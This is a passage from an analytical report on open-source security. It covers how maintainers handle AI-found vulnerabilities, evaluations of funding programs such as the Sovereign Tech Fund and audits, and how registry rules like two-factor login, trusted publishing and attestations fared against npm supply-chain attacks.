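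The 11 percent rate of real vulnerabilities partly reflects a stricter standard, since curl had recently stopped treating far-fetched problems as vulnerabilities. Many of the reports included a suggested patch. A few of these patches were almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to work out the fix by hand.

Within a month the team had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems, or about 73 percent, compared with 12 percent across Anthropic's reports. The project's lead developer is paid to work on it, and the work also required a group of people who already felt close to their limit.

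### Mozilla and companies that fix their own code

Firefox is open source, like curl, but Mozilla employs engineers to work on it. Firefox 150 fixed 271 security bugs that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

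Mozilla's own staff built a system that ran Anthropic's model on one file at a time and had it write a test demonstrating each bug. The system then removed duplicates and passed the remaining bugs into the usual process for security fixes. The engineers who had to fix the bugs helped tune the system. More than 100 people contributed code to the 271 fixes, an average of fewer than three each, but Mozilla still describes long days over several months.

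Mozilla announced how many bugs it had fixed in one Firefox release but not how many reports were still open, so the figure doesn't show what share of the reported bugs was fixed.

The same gap affects Anthropic's figure for companies. In May it said that customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's own code, had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers patched in the whole period the dashboard covers. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. This is plausible, but Anthropic did not publish how many flaws the tool had found, how serious they were or how many companies took part. The companies' patches would amount to over half of 4,000 flaws but only about 5% of 40,000, which would be a lower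 share than the volunteers fixed.

A study of large companies has better data. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared companies that had early access to Mythos with Chinese and Russian technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Disclosures by the companies with access more than doubled relative to the others, and those companies fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. So a well-staffed vendor can apparently handle far more findings without slowing down. But the study covers only published flaws. A vendor that finds a flaw in its own product can keep it private until a fix is ready, so a backlog like the one on Anthropic's dashboard would not appear in these data.

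Mosk found that the share of the companies' published flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4 percent, but the number exploited did not change. If attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 published flaws, and the companies then publish 1,500 more that nobody exploits, the share falls from 1.4 to 0.56 percent even though there are just as many attacks. Mosk suggests that defenders are finding flaws before attackers do, which may be right, but the falling share is weak evidence for it.

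The wider record fits Mosk's finding on speed. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, found that the number of published vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026 while the time from report to fix hardly changed. Either developers are now repairing many more flaws each month, or the slowest repairs are not yet in the records. Anthropic's backlog suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

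### Supplying the patch

OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits began a program in June that tries to do more of the maintainers' work. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that engineers first ask a project what help it wants. They then use OpenAI's models to look for flaws, check every finding by hand, and write and test patches. The maintainers decide what to accept.

Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that the engineers proposed 64 changes to 19 projects in the first week, and that maintainers had accepted 37 of them by the time it was published. After receiving a private report of eight problems, the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours.

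The latest totals, which Trail of Bits publishes without a date, cover 70 codebases:

| Status | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed, no fix proposed yet | 1,357 | 67% |
| Fix proposed, awaiting a decision | 213 | 10% |
| Fix merged | 466 | 23% |
| All | 2,036 | 100% |

The merged share is almost twice Anthropic's 12 percent. But even with a team of professional engineers, two-thirds of the reports had no proposed fix. The "confirmed" group may include some rejected reports, because the published total covers reports closed during checking.

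One project can have a big effect on these percentages. More than a hundred of the listed reports concern Scapy, a Python tool for analyzing network traffic, and some look very similar. In three of them, an incomplete header in encrypted traffic stops Scapy from recording. If one fix would resolve all three, counting reports overstates the remaining work.

A much smaller effort, *OSS-CRS* (2026), sent maintainers human-checked patches from a winning AI Cyber Challenge system. Three of the ten flaws had been fixed by the time the results were published.

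The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j, has tried to reduce how much checking volunteers must do when they receive reports. In August it scanned 230 of its code repositories with a newer Mythos model. *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (Apache Software Foundation, 2026) describes how 75 project committees first wrote down what their software should protect against and which risks they had chosen to accept. That cut the cost of scanning by about a fifth and filtered out findings that the projects would have rejected. Each report came with a separately reviewed draft patch. Apache has not yet said how many of the flaws its projects have fixed.

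### Openness or repair capacity

| Who repairs the flaws | Code | Reports | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers who receive Anthropic's reports | Open | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Maintainers with help from Patch the Planet | Open | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
| curl's team, November reports | Open | 45, of which 41 real | 30 | 73% of the real problems |
| Mozilla, Firefox 150 | Open | Not published | 271 | Unknown |
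| Companies using Claude Security | Mostly private | Not published | Over 2,100 | Unknown |

These samples are not matched, because the flaws differ in severity and in how long ago they were reported. The projects also selected themselves to some extent, since curl asked for its scan and Patch the Planet works with maintainers who want help. Mozilla and Anthropic chose which successes to announce. A fair test would take similar projects with similar backlogs, give engineers to half of them at random and compare the number of fixes after six months.

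Even so, visible code cannot explain the differences among the first four rows, because all of those projects have it. The projects differ in how many skilled people are available to repair the flaws and how much of the work somebody else has already done. The comparison is much weaker evidence about whether private code is easier to keep secure, because companies' backlogs are hidden.

Mozilla's paid engineers also knew the code, controlled the release schedule and could adjust the search when it produced too many findings. A project that hired two strangers to write patches would gain only some of that capacity.

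*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) proposes judging these programs by the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time, instead of by how many flaws they find. The cost of one fix is roughly:

maintainer hours per fix = hours to check a report ÷ share of reports worth fixing + hours to repair and release

Suppose checking a report takes two hours, and writing and releasing a fix takes six. If one report in ten is worth fixing, a maintainer spends 26 hours per fix, including the time spent checking the other nine. If somebody has filtered the reports so that nine in ten are worth fixing, the total falls to about eight hours. A good patch that cuts the repair work to two hours brings it down to about four. A maintainer with 20 hours a week could then fix almost five flaws a week, compared with fewer than one without the filtering and the patch. Finding more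 flaws lengthens the queue without changing the time each fix takes.

Outsiders can do most of the work of fixing a bug, but somebody with authority over the project still has to accept the patch and release it. Akrites, which the Linux Foundation launched in June with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others, gives maintainers a shared response team and a single channel for reports of serious flaws (Lagonsin, 2026, *Linux Foundation launches Akrites to fix open source flaws*). It also offers to step in as a last resort, though Wheeler (2026), who works at the foundation but not on Akrites, pointed out that this applies only when a project has no active maintainer. Akrites can help an active maintainer who has 40 reports waiting, but the maintainer still decides whether to release a fix.

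## Evaluations of funding

If known flaws stay open because too few people are available to repair them, paying for more of that work should make software safer. Funders now spend millions of dollars a year on that assumption. Evaluations of the spending measure three different things:

- Activity is how much work a project does, such as the number of changes to its code.
- Practices are habits that experts expect to prevent or catch flaws, such as having a second person review each change.
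- Security outcomes are fewer flaws, faster repairs and less damage from attacks.

More activity in a project does not mean it has adopted better practices, and a project that follows every recommended practice can still miss a serious flaw. None of the evaluations randomized funding, so researchers have to estimate what the funded projects would have done without it.

### The Sovereign Tech Fund

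*Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026), the study with the best design, evaluated four of the Sovereign Tech Fund's 187 projects. The German government launched the fund in 2022 to pay for the upkeep of widely used open-source software. Its contracts start at €50,000 and last from six months to two years. The four projects were the Python registry PyPI, the Ruby registry RubyGems, the programming language Fortran, and curl, and the study covered 12 of their code repositories. All four came from the fund's pilot round, so they had the longest record since receiving money.

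Domenech Burin first chose 62 unfunded repositories that resembled the funded ones in popularity and in how much other software depended on them. The next step was to estimate what the funded repositories would have done without the money, using the generalized synthetic control method:

1. Look for a few patterns in how activity in the unfunded repositories rose and fell over the years.
2. Use each funded repository's record before the contract to measure how strongly it followed each pattern.
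3. Combine those strengths with the patterns after the contract date to predict the repository's activity without funding.
4. Subtract the prediction from what happened, and average the differences.

The calculation uses logarithms, so a difference corresponds to a ratio. Suppose there is only one pattern, which rises from 1.0 to 1.1, and a repository has followed it with a strength of 4. The prediction is 4 × 1.1 = 4.4 on the log scale, or about 81 commits (recorded changes to the code) per quarter. If the repository had 199 commits, the difference is about 0.89, or 2.4 times as many commits as predicted.

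That is also the study's actual estimate for commits. The table converts all the estimates into percentages. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if funding had no effect.

| Measure | Estimated change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| New issues (bug reports and requests) | +249% | 0.0001 |
| Commits | +144% | 0.006 |
| New pull requests | +138% | 0.04 |
| Merged pull requests | +175% | 0.04 |
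| Releases | −48% | 0.06 |
| Closed issues | +127% | 0.16 |
| Contributors | +3% | 0.93 |

The first four changes are statistically significant at the 0.05 level. Domenech Burin concluded that the money led existing developers to do more work but did not bring in new ones or clear the backlog faster.

The conclusion about the backlog is weak. The estimated increase in closed issues is large, but the study was too small to distinguish it from chance. The fall in releases narrowly missed the significance threshold. If real, it would matter for security, because most users receive fixes through releases. Testing seven measures also makes it more likely that at least one result is significant by chance. If the threshold is divided by seven to correct for this, only the results for new issues and commits remain significant.

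Even the result for commits is imprecise. Before the funding began, the model's predictions for a single quarter were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.2, almost as large as the estimated effect. Averaging over many quarters reduces that error, but the repositories belong to only four projects. (The paper also reports 54 quarters of data before funding, although its records start in 2015, which leaves room for only about 30.)

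The method assumes that the funded repositories would have kept following the same patterns without the money. This assumption fails if a project applied for money because its developers were already planning a burst of work. A better comparison group would be projects that the agency shortlisted but could not afford to fund. Domenech Burin could not use them because they had not agreed to let researchers use their data.

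Domenech Burin works for the Sovereign Tech Agency, which runs the fund, so the agency is in effect studying its own program. The public code and data make the analysis easier to check, and the paper includes results unfavorable to the fund.

Some of the increase in activity is work the projects had agreed to do. The contract with curl, for example, paid for work on 122 known bugs. But the increase also bears on a common worry about paying volunteers. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (Osborne, Sharratt and colleagues, 2024) warns that money can change contributors' motives and the balance between paid and unpaid work. If paid work had merely replaced unpaid work, total activity would not have risen.

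None of the seven measures is a security outcome. More commits may mean more repairs but also, as Meneely's Linux data suggested, more flaws. New issues are just as ambiguous, since they may come from interested users, new bugs or AI-generated noise.

### OpenSSL after Heartbleed

Evidence from OpenSSL relates more directly to security, though it comes from a single project. After Heartbleed, a flaw caused by a missing length check, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a code audit. Donations paid for two more developers. Walden examined what changed in the project between Heartbleed and 2019.

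Walden used regression discontinuity, which fits one straight line to the months before a cutoff date and another to the months after it:

y = α + τD + β₁(t − c) + β₂D(t − c)

Here y is the measure in month t, c is the cutoff, and D is 0 before the cutoff and 1 afterwards. The main estimate is τ, the jump at the cutoff. For commits per month, the line stood at 46 just before Heartbleed and jumped by 122, so activity more than tripled. The number of people whose changes entered the code each month rose from about 7 to 21.

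The code itself improved in 2015. The developers removed old features and about 11 percent of the program's statements, and its average complexity fell by about 7 percent on a standard measure. Walden chose the cutoff for these measures, February 2015, partly by looking for the month when they jumped, so the model was bound to show a jump there. The project also reformatted all its code that month, which may have affected some of the measurements without making the program simpler.

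The record of vulnerabilities has three periods:

| | Before Heartbleed | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published vulnerabilities | 64 | 91 | 22 |
| Per year | 4.0 | 30.3 | 7.3 |
| Average severity, out of 10 | 5.63 | 5.25 | 4.18 |

By the end of 2016 the project had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, more than in its previous history. Walden counts this as an improvement because all but five already existed in code written before Heartbleed.

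The small number of flaws found in newer code is weaker evidence that the developers had started to write safer code. OpenSSL's flaws last about seven years on average, according to Alexopoulos and colleagues. At that rate, by the end of 2016 people would have found only about a sixth of the flaws introduced since Heartbleed. The figures for 2017 to 2019 are more encouraging. People were searching much harder than before Heartbleed, yet they found about as many flaws per year as in the four years before it, and the flaws were less severe.

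How much of this did the money cause? Several other things changed at about the same time:

- Heartbleed made OpenSSL famous, which attracted volunteers and researchers looking for flaws.
- From July 2014 a core developer had to review every change.
- The project moved to GitHub, where outsiders could contribute more easily.
- Developers resumed using a code scanner that they had apparently neglected since 2009, and later added automated testing.

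Some of these changes cost little, but others depended indirectly on the money. For example, the initiative supported the team's first in-person meeting, where members drafted policies on security and releases. Walden's study cannot separate the effect of the four salaries from that of the publicity because it had no comparison project, such as a similar library that received only the money or only the publicity.

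The case shows that a neglected project can recover without closing its code or giving control to one company. But it is unusually favorable, because few projects get worldwide attention along with their first full-time developers.

### Funding and security practices

DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, looked for a pattern across many more projects in *O$$ Security* (2024). It took 1,000 popular packages each from the Python and JavaScript registries, ranking the Python packages by downloads and the JavaScript ones by how many other packages depended on them. It then checked each project for signs of six types of funding, including Tidelift's payments, GitHub sponsorships and donations through Open Collective.

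They measured practices with Scorecard, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation. Scorecard automatically checks a project for practices such as reviewing changes, signing releases and fixing known vulnerabilities, and gives it an overall score from 0 to 10.

In Python, projects funded through Tidelift, Open Collective or organizational sponsorship on GitHub scored roughly a point or more higher than unfunded ones. In JavaScript, only Open Collective and organizational sponsorship were associated with higher scores. Sponsoring individual developers made little or no difference, and funded JavaScript projects were less likely than unfunded ones to protect their main code from unreviewed changes.

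Projects with several sources of funding tended to score higher still. This is the most direct evidence here about dispersed funding, but popular and well-run projects probably attract more funders. The researchers recorded which types of funding each project had but not the amounts, so they could not test whether larger sums bring better practices.

Part of the correlation is also built into the measurements. Tidelift required its projects to publish a security policy, and Scorecard awards points for having one. It also awards points for active maintainers and for contributors from several companies, and these traits may be why a project attracted sponsors. DFRLab acknowledges that good practices may lead to funding as easily as they result from it.

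Funders' reasons for choosing projects are also unclear. Ruohonen, Choudhary and Alami (2024), in *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software*, read the published descriptions of 44 grants by the Sovereign Tech Agency and 24 by OpenSSF. They concluded that neither security nor a project's need for long-term support could fully explain the choices. Without knowing why a project received money, researchers will struggle to find a similar unfunded project for comparison.

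### What different funders pay for

Funders pay for different kinds of work and leave different amounts of it to the maintainers, but the studies so far mostly treat funding as one thing.

| Form of funding | What the money buys | Who repairs the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance contract | Agreed development work | Developers the contract pays |
| Security staff | Continuing attention from a specialist | Staff and maintainers |
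| Audit | A search by outside experts for a limited time | Maintainers, often with the auditors' help |
| Training | Some of the maintainers' time, and advice | Maintainers |
| Free fuzzing | Continuous automated testing | Maintainers |
| Bug bounty | Reports from anyone who wants the reward | Maintainers |

The backlog of AI-found flaws suggests that the last column may matter most.

### Security staff

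Alpha-Omega, an OpenSSF project funded by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, concentrates on paying people. Its *2024 Annual Report* lists nearly $4.5 million in grants and help with staffing security teams at ten organizations. According to GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*, GitHub, Anthropic, Amazon, Google and OpenAI have since committed a combined $12.5 million to the project.

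The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts more than 400 open-source projects, used its grant for a shared security team. The team made multi-factor login mandatory for every Eclipse code repository, and the foundation resolved all vulnerabilities reported in 2024 before publishing them. The login requirement directly addresses the weakest-link problem. It also shows that a foundation can centralize one part of security while its projects still make their own decisions about code.

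Alpha-Omega also paid for work on Linux that removed a risky way of reserving memory and let the compiler, which turns source code into working software, catch certain mistakes automatically. The developers found and fixed major bugs during this work. Unlike fixing flaws one at a time, such work can prevent future mistakes of the same kind.

Alpha-Omega writes that "we now have proof" that paying people produces security, but the evidence in its annual report falls short of proof. For example, Alpha-Omega says that a full-time security engineer helped Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, respond faster to security reports, but it gives no response times from before or after. The claim is plausible, and Alpha-Omega could test it using the dates on those reports.

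### Audits

The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) hires security firms to audit open-source projects. It has better figures than most funders, though they do not all agree. OSTIF states on its website that its audits in 2025 produced 231 findings and that projects fixed over 98 percent of them. The breakdown in OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report* implies a lower share:

| Severity | Findings | Share fixed | Fixed |
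|---|---|---|---|
| Critical or high | 16 | 100% | 16 |
| Medium | 34 | 100% | 34 |
| Low or informational | 181 | 80% | About 145 |
| All | 231 | 84% | About 195 |

Two of OSTIF's other reports give a fix rate of 95 percent for the least severe findings in particular programs. Even at that rate, the overall fix rate would be 96 percent. The difference has little effect on security, because in both accounts projects fixed every finding of medium severity or worse.

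Even 84 percent is far above the 12 percent of Anthropic's reports that maintainers had patched by November. The number of findings per project does not explain the difference, since OSTIF's 24 published audits averaged about ten findings each and Anthropic sent seven or eight reports per project. But a project agrees to an audit in advance and helps decide its scope, and the auditing firms often help with repairs. In five related Java libraries, for example, auditors reported 19 issues and supplied patches for 14. Projects that agree to an audit may also have more time for repairs than those that receive unsolicited reports. OpenAI's Patch the Planet, which also asks projects what help they want, has the same advantage.

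OSTIF's reports on two of its programs allow a rough calculation of what such an audit costs per flaw. OSTIF (2026) describes its program for the Sovereign Tech Agency, and the *CNCF Managed Audit Program Report 2025* (OSTIF, 2026) describes its program for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes.

| | Sovereign Tech Agency | CNCF |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | $642,000 | Over $500,000 |
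| All findings | 66 | 112 |
| Cost per finding | $9,700 | At least $4,500 |
| Medium or worse, all fixed | 27 | 38 |
| Cost per flaw of medium severity or worse | $23,800 | At least $13,200 |

The second program was not necessarily almost twice as efficient, because the agency's money also paid for lasting improvements to automated testing, which the calculation leaves out. Cost per flaw also makes audits of bad code look like the best value. The curl audit found only two minor configuration issues, so it would rank as the worst value by this measure, even though a careful search that finds nothing serious is useful to everyone who relies on the code.

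Fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if attackers would have exploited it. Before large companies had access to Mythos, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of their published flaws within a month, according to Mosk's study. If the same share applied to the agency's 27 more serious flaws, preventing one exploitation would cost about $1.7 million. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on Log4Shell, which at $50 an hour is nearly as much. But few flaws are that damaging, and the exploitation rate in audited open-source code could be very different.

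### Training tied to payment

GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund pays maintainers to learn about security. According to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security in the AI era*, each project receives $10,000, with $6,000 paid during a three-week course and $2,000 at each of the security check-ins after six and twelve months.

GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* reports that 71 projects in the first two sessions fixed over 1,100 problems that GitHub's code scanner had detected. Some of these may have been false alarms or harmless mistakes, as with any scanner. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) gives totals of 138 projects and $1.38 million after three sessions. It reports that 99 percent of the projects in the third session finished with GitHub's core security features enabled, and that projects across all three sessions had published 191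 new CVEs.

Using security features is a practice, not an outcome, and GitHub does not say how many of the projects had already enabled them. The CVEs might reflect more searching for vulnerabilities or a greater willingness to publish them. There was no comparison group, and GitHub has an interest in showing that its tools work. Still, many maintainers in Ayala and colleagues' survey had not enabled such features because they did not know about them, and a short course is a sensible way to teach them.

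A maintainer of Log4j who took the course said that with such training five years earlier, "maybe Log4Shell wouldn't be here today". The Cyber Safety Review Board likewise thought that a review by someone with the right experience could have caught the flaw. But three weeks of training may not provide that experience.

AsyncAPI took part in the fund's third session, which began in September 2025. The npm worm hit it that November, and in July 2026 attackers got in again through a flaw in its build process. Securing build processes was a common task for projects in the program. One failure among 138 projects does not show that the training was ineffective, but the fund's counts of enabled features would not have revealed these breaches. GitHub could publish how many trained projects attackers later breached, and the same figure for similar projects that applied but were not accepted.

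### Free fuzzing

Google's OSS-Fuzz provides free continuous fuzzing for open-source projects. Walden found a recorded discovery method for 16 of 177 OpenSSL vulnerabilities. All 16 came from fuzzing, nine of them from OSS-Fuzz. This is a good sign, although people who use a tool may be more likely to record their method than people who read code.

Unlike an audit, fuzzing is cheap to repeat after every change. But it mostly finds mistakes that make a program crash or misuse memory, whereas in Log4Shell the program did what its developers had designed it to do.

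A free testing service also needs someone to maintain it. When auditors started work on LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, its OSS-Fuzz setup had stopped working properly. OSTIF reports that the auditors repaired it, increased the code it covered from 1.1 million to 2.4 million lines, and fixed 11 possible security flaws that OSS-Fuzz had reported. The project needed money for the repairs even though the testing was free. The xz attack exposed another weakness, since by then Google's OSS-Fuzz was sending its reports to Jia Tan.

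### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders for each valid report of a vulnerability. This suits the best-effort case in Varian's model, because a reward may attract the one person who knows how to find a certain flaw. However, the maintainers still have to check the reports.

Ellis and Bollampalli's study *Bug Bounties and FOSS*, published by the Sovereign Tech Agency, found that bounties can help in specific circumstances. One of its recommendations is "Bounty Last, not First". In Osborne and colleagues' summary of the reasoning, a mature project can benefit from a bounty once it has basic security practices in place, but a bounty may overwhelm a project that is short of maintainers.

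AI has made that danger worse by changing what it costs to submit a bad report. Somebody who cares only about money will send a report if

chance that the project accepts it × reward > cost of writing it

Suppose the reward is $500 and a careless report has a 1 percent chance of success, so it is worth $5 on average. If it takes an hour to write something plausible, hardly anyone will bother. If an AI model can write it for 50 cents, sending hundreds is profitable. The project then receives 100 careless reports for each one it accepts. If each takes half an hour to review, its maintainers spend 50 hours to find one real flaw, on top of the $500 reward.

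Curl ended its bounty for this reason. After the payments stopped, reports became both better and more frequent. The end of the bounty may have had little to do with this, since AI tools had become much better at finding real flaws in the meantime. Either way, a project that already has more valid reports than it can handle gains little by paying for more. The money would probably do more good paying someone to check the reports and write the fixes.

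### After the money stops

Improvements to code can outlast the grant that funded them, unlike a security engineer, who leaves when the salary ends. Walden found that the complexity of OpenSSL's code was still falling in 2019, that its formatting had become only slightly less consistent since the cleanup, and that the project was still following the practices it had adopted.

Less famous projects may find it harder to get funding. Osborne and colleagues cite an evaluation of Germany's Prototype Fund, which gave €12.3 million to 293 new open-source projects. About 60 percent continued development after the grant ended, but over half had trouble finding further money. Most of the projects were young, so many of them would have stopped for other reasons.

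Practices can lapse too when the payments for them end. DFRLab describes a study in which Tidelift paid 26 projects to improve their Scorecard results. Their scores rose steadily over 20 months, while the average for other projects stayed flat or fell. When Tidelift asked the maintainers whether they would continue the work without the payments, 55 percent were neutral or thought it unlikely.

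## Evaluations of rules for access, review and release

Changing the rules for who may publish a release costs much less than paying people, and a registry can impose a rule on hundreds of thousands of maintainers at once. The ChainDrop worm of August 2026 is a hard test of such rules because keyv, the first package it infected, already used the release method that registries recommend. The table shows how each rule would have affected keyv 6.0.0, the infected release.

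| Rule | Who imposes it | Failure it targets | Effect on keyv 6.0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | Registry | Stolen passwords | None: the attackers needed no npm login |
| Trusted publishing | Project, by choice | Stolen publishing tokens | None: the attackers used it |
| Provenance attestation | Project, often automatically | Packages built outside the project's normal process | None: the record was accurate |
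| Second reviewer | Project | One hijacked or malicious account | Would probably have stopped it |
| Staged publishing | Project; npm's default for new setups since September 2026 | Stolen build credentials | Would probably have stopped it |
| Delay before installation | Users and their tools | Malicious releases that someone soon finds | Protected anyone who waited a day |

### Compulsory two-factor login

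Two-factor login requires something in addition to a password, usually a hardware key or a code from a phone app. Both large registries, npm and PyPI, first required it for the packages with the most users. GitHub set 31 May 2022 as the date the rule would apply to maintainers of npm's top 500 packages (*Enhanced 2FA experience for your npm account*, 2022). Maintainers of packages with more than a million weekly downloads or 500 dependents were to follow later that year. PyPI started with critical projects in July 2022, offered 4,000 free hardware keys, and extended the rule to every user on 1 January 2024 (PyPI, 2024).

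Part of the motive was the registry's shortage of people. PyPI (2023) explained that a very small group of volunteers handled reports of stolen accounts, usually as emergencies, and that fewer takeovers would make this work routine.

A 2022 phishing attack on PyPI, before the mandate, shows why the registries wanted it. Attackers tricked several maintainers into entering their passwords on a fake site and then released malware under their names. Accounts with hardware keys were not vulnerable, according to TechTarget's *PyPI phishing renews call for mandatory 2FA, package signing*. But neither registry seems to have published yearly takeover rates from before and after its mandate, so nobody can say how many attacks the rule prevented.

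Later attacks reveal three gaps. The first concerned old accounts whose owners had never turned on two-factor login. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2024) describes how administrators froze about 120 accounts three months after the deadline for all users to turn it on. The administrators then began requiring users without two-factor login to confirm their email address before doing anything else, including turning it on. Without that check, somebody with a stolen password could register their own phone as the second factor.

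The second gap is that attackers can trick people into giving away a login code as well as a password. In July 2025 attackers ran a fake PyPI site that passed each victim's password and code to the real one. Hardware keys resisted this because the browser checks the site's address before using the key. That September, attackers deceived the maintainer of chalk, whose packages were far above npm's threshold for compulsory two-factor login. PyPI (2025) reported that just over 52 percent of its active users had a second factor that resists phishing by the end of 2025. It asks users who rely on codes to confirm logins from new devices by email.

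The third gap is the largest. A program that publishes packages automatically cannot type a code, so npm lets some tokens skip the second factor, and worms steal those tokens. GitHub has closed this gap in steps:

- In December 2025 it cancelled npm's oldest type of token and limited new publishing tokens to 90 days, but kept the exemption for automation, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025).
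- On 31 July 2026 it stopped exempt tokens from adding maintainers or creating further tokens. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) sets January 2027 as the target for ending their power to publish directly.

ChainDrop struck four days after the July change and spread with tokens that could still publish.

### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing removes the stored publishing token, so a thief who copies a project's stored secrets won't find one among them. A maintainer tells the registry which code repository and which automated build process may publish a package. Each time that process runs, the build service issues a short-lived signed statement of its identity. The registry accepts the release if the statement matches the maintainer's instructions.

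PyPI counted more than 50,000 projects using trusted publishing by the end of 2025, and over 20 percent of the files uploaded that year came through it. npm has offered trusted publishing since July 2025. In October 2026, npm began cancelling any trusted-publishing setup that does not produce a release within 48 hours, so that a forgotten setup cannot authorize a release later (Smith, 2026, *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*).

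The best data on failures of trusted publishing come from *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which examined every npm malware advisory in GitHub's database from April 2023 to September 2026 and identified 1,654 packages that attackers had taken over. Attackers had published 119 of the 4,229 malicious versions, or about 3 percent, through the project's own trusted publisher. This low share is weak evidence that trusted publishing prevents takeovers, because most of the period came before npm offered it and many packages still don't use it. A fair comparison would need the yearly rate of takeovers among similar packages with and without it.

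Some projects adopt trusted publishing but leave older publishing methods enabled. Attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular Python package for image recognition, twice in December 2024, first through the project's own build process and then with an old token that nobody had revoked. In March 2026 attackers took over the npm account of the lead maintainer of axios, a JavaScript package for web requests. They used it to publish two malicious versions, although earlier releases had come through a trusted publisher.

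Likhith found that the keyv attackers published all 11 of the first infected packages without a long-lived npm token. Trusted publishing had made the maintainer's GitHub account the weakest point instead of the token, and control of that account was enough to start the release process.

### What an attestation proves

A provenance attestation is a signed record of where a package came from. The attestation for keyv 6.0.0 correctly listed the keyv repository, its usual release process and the exact version of the code that the process had built, but the attackers had written that version.

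An attestation therefore proves that a particular build process produced a package from particular source code. It does not prove that:

- the maintainer approved the code,
- the code is harmless, or
- nobody interfered with the build while it ran.

The attack on TanStack in May 2026 exploited the last of these. Its 84 malicious releases also carried valid attestations, but their source code was clean and the attackers had corrupted the build. SLSA (2026), the project that maintains the main standard for provenance, explains that npm's attestations meet Level 2 of its scale, which requires a hosted build service and a signed record. Level 3 also requires the service to prevent builds from tampering with each other or reaching the signing key. This would have blocked the TanStack attackers' route, but it would not have helped with keyv, where an uncorrupted build packaged malicious code.

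The most useful signal may be a missing attestation. If a package's earlier releases all had attestations and a new one does not, somebody may have published it with a stolen token. The package installer pnpm can refuse such releases. Santos-Grueiro tested this rule on 41 malicious releases from 12 documented thefts of tokens or accounts, and it flagged 17 of them, in five of the thefts. In the other seven, the package had never had an attestation, so a missing one was not a warning sign. Santos-Grueiro estimates that the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding their own attestations, because pnpm checks that an attestation exists but not whether it names the right project.

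The rule also blocks legitimate releases. It stopped pnpm from installing the latest version of 1.6 percent of the 1,000 most popular npm packages and 7.6 percent of a sample of recently updated ones. Among the popular packages, 14 of the 16 failures came from one release of semver, a package that compares version numbers. That release was a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. Within 90 days of the 12 thefts, the rule flagged the 17 malicious releases and 60 harmless ones, 56 of which came from one project.

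The share of packages with attestations depends on which packages a study counts. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) found them on the latest release of only 2.0 to 6.6 percent of packages, depending on the registry. Santos-Grueiro found them on 51 percent of popular npm packages and 26 percent of randomly chosen ones, but included only packages with at least four releases since April 2024. The lower figures include many abandoned packages, so the higher ones probably better reflect the code that people install.

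Only 17.5 percent of the packages that attackers took over had an attestation or a trusted publisher beforehand. This share does not establish that these measures deter attackers, because npm attestations did not exist for most of the software's history and a few large campaigns dominate the count. Santos-Grueiro's 95 percent interval for the share, 6.5 to 43.9 percent, is also too wide to support that conclusion.

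Attestations have more clearly helped investigators. Martin-Jones's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* describes how responders to the Ultralytics attack could audit what the attackers had done because the project used attestations. Likhith likewise traced keyv 6.0.0 to the attackers' exact change.

### Second reviewers and second approvals

A project on GitHub can require a second person to approve any change to its main branch. This rule targets a failure that the other rules miss, in which an attacker controls one legitimate account. Walton (2026) reports in *ChainDrop* that the keyv attackers pushed their code straight to the main branch. Either keyv had no such rule, or the maintainer's account could override it.

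There is little evidence on how compulsory review affects security outcomes. OpenSSL made review compulsory in 2014, but it gained money, staff and publicity in the same year, so the effect of review is hard to separate. The review experiments suggest that a second reader often misses an unfamiliar flaw, especially if nobody has mentioned security. Stopping a hijacked account is easier, since the reviewer only has to notice a change that the supposed author cannot explain. No study seems to have compared account takeovers in projects with and without compulsory review.

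Nearly half of the maintainers in Tidelift's 2024 survey worked alone and had nobody to ask for a review. Staged publishing, which npm introduced in May 2026, gives them a substitute for that review. The build process uploads a release, npm holds it back, and a maintainer must approve it with a second authentication factor before anyone can install it. According to Heglas's *Rok po Shai-Hulud* (2026), by September npm had made staging the default for new trusted-publishing setups and was allowing approval only after a malware scan.

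Because the same person can approve their own release, staging answers a narrower question than review does. It confirms that the maintainer meant to publish something and leaves open whether the code is safe. Its value depends on how often attackers who have one login also get the other:

chance of a malicious release = chance of losing the GitHub account × chance of also losing the npm login

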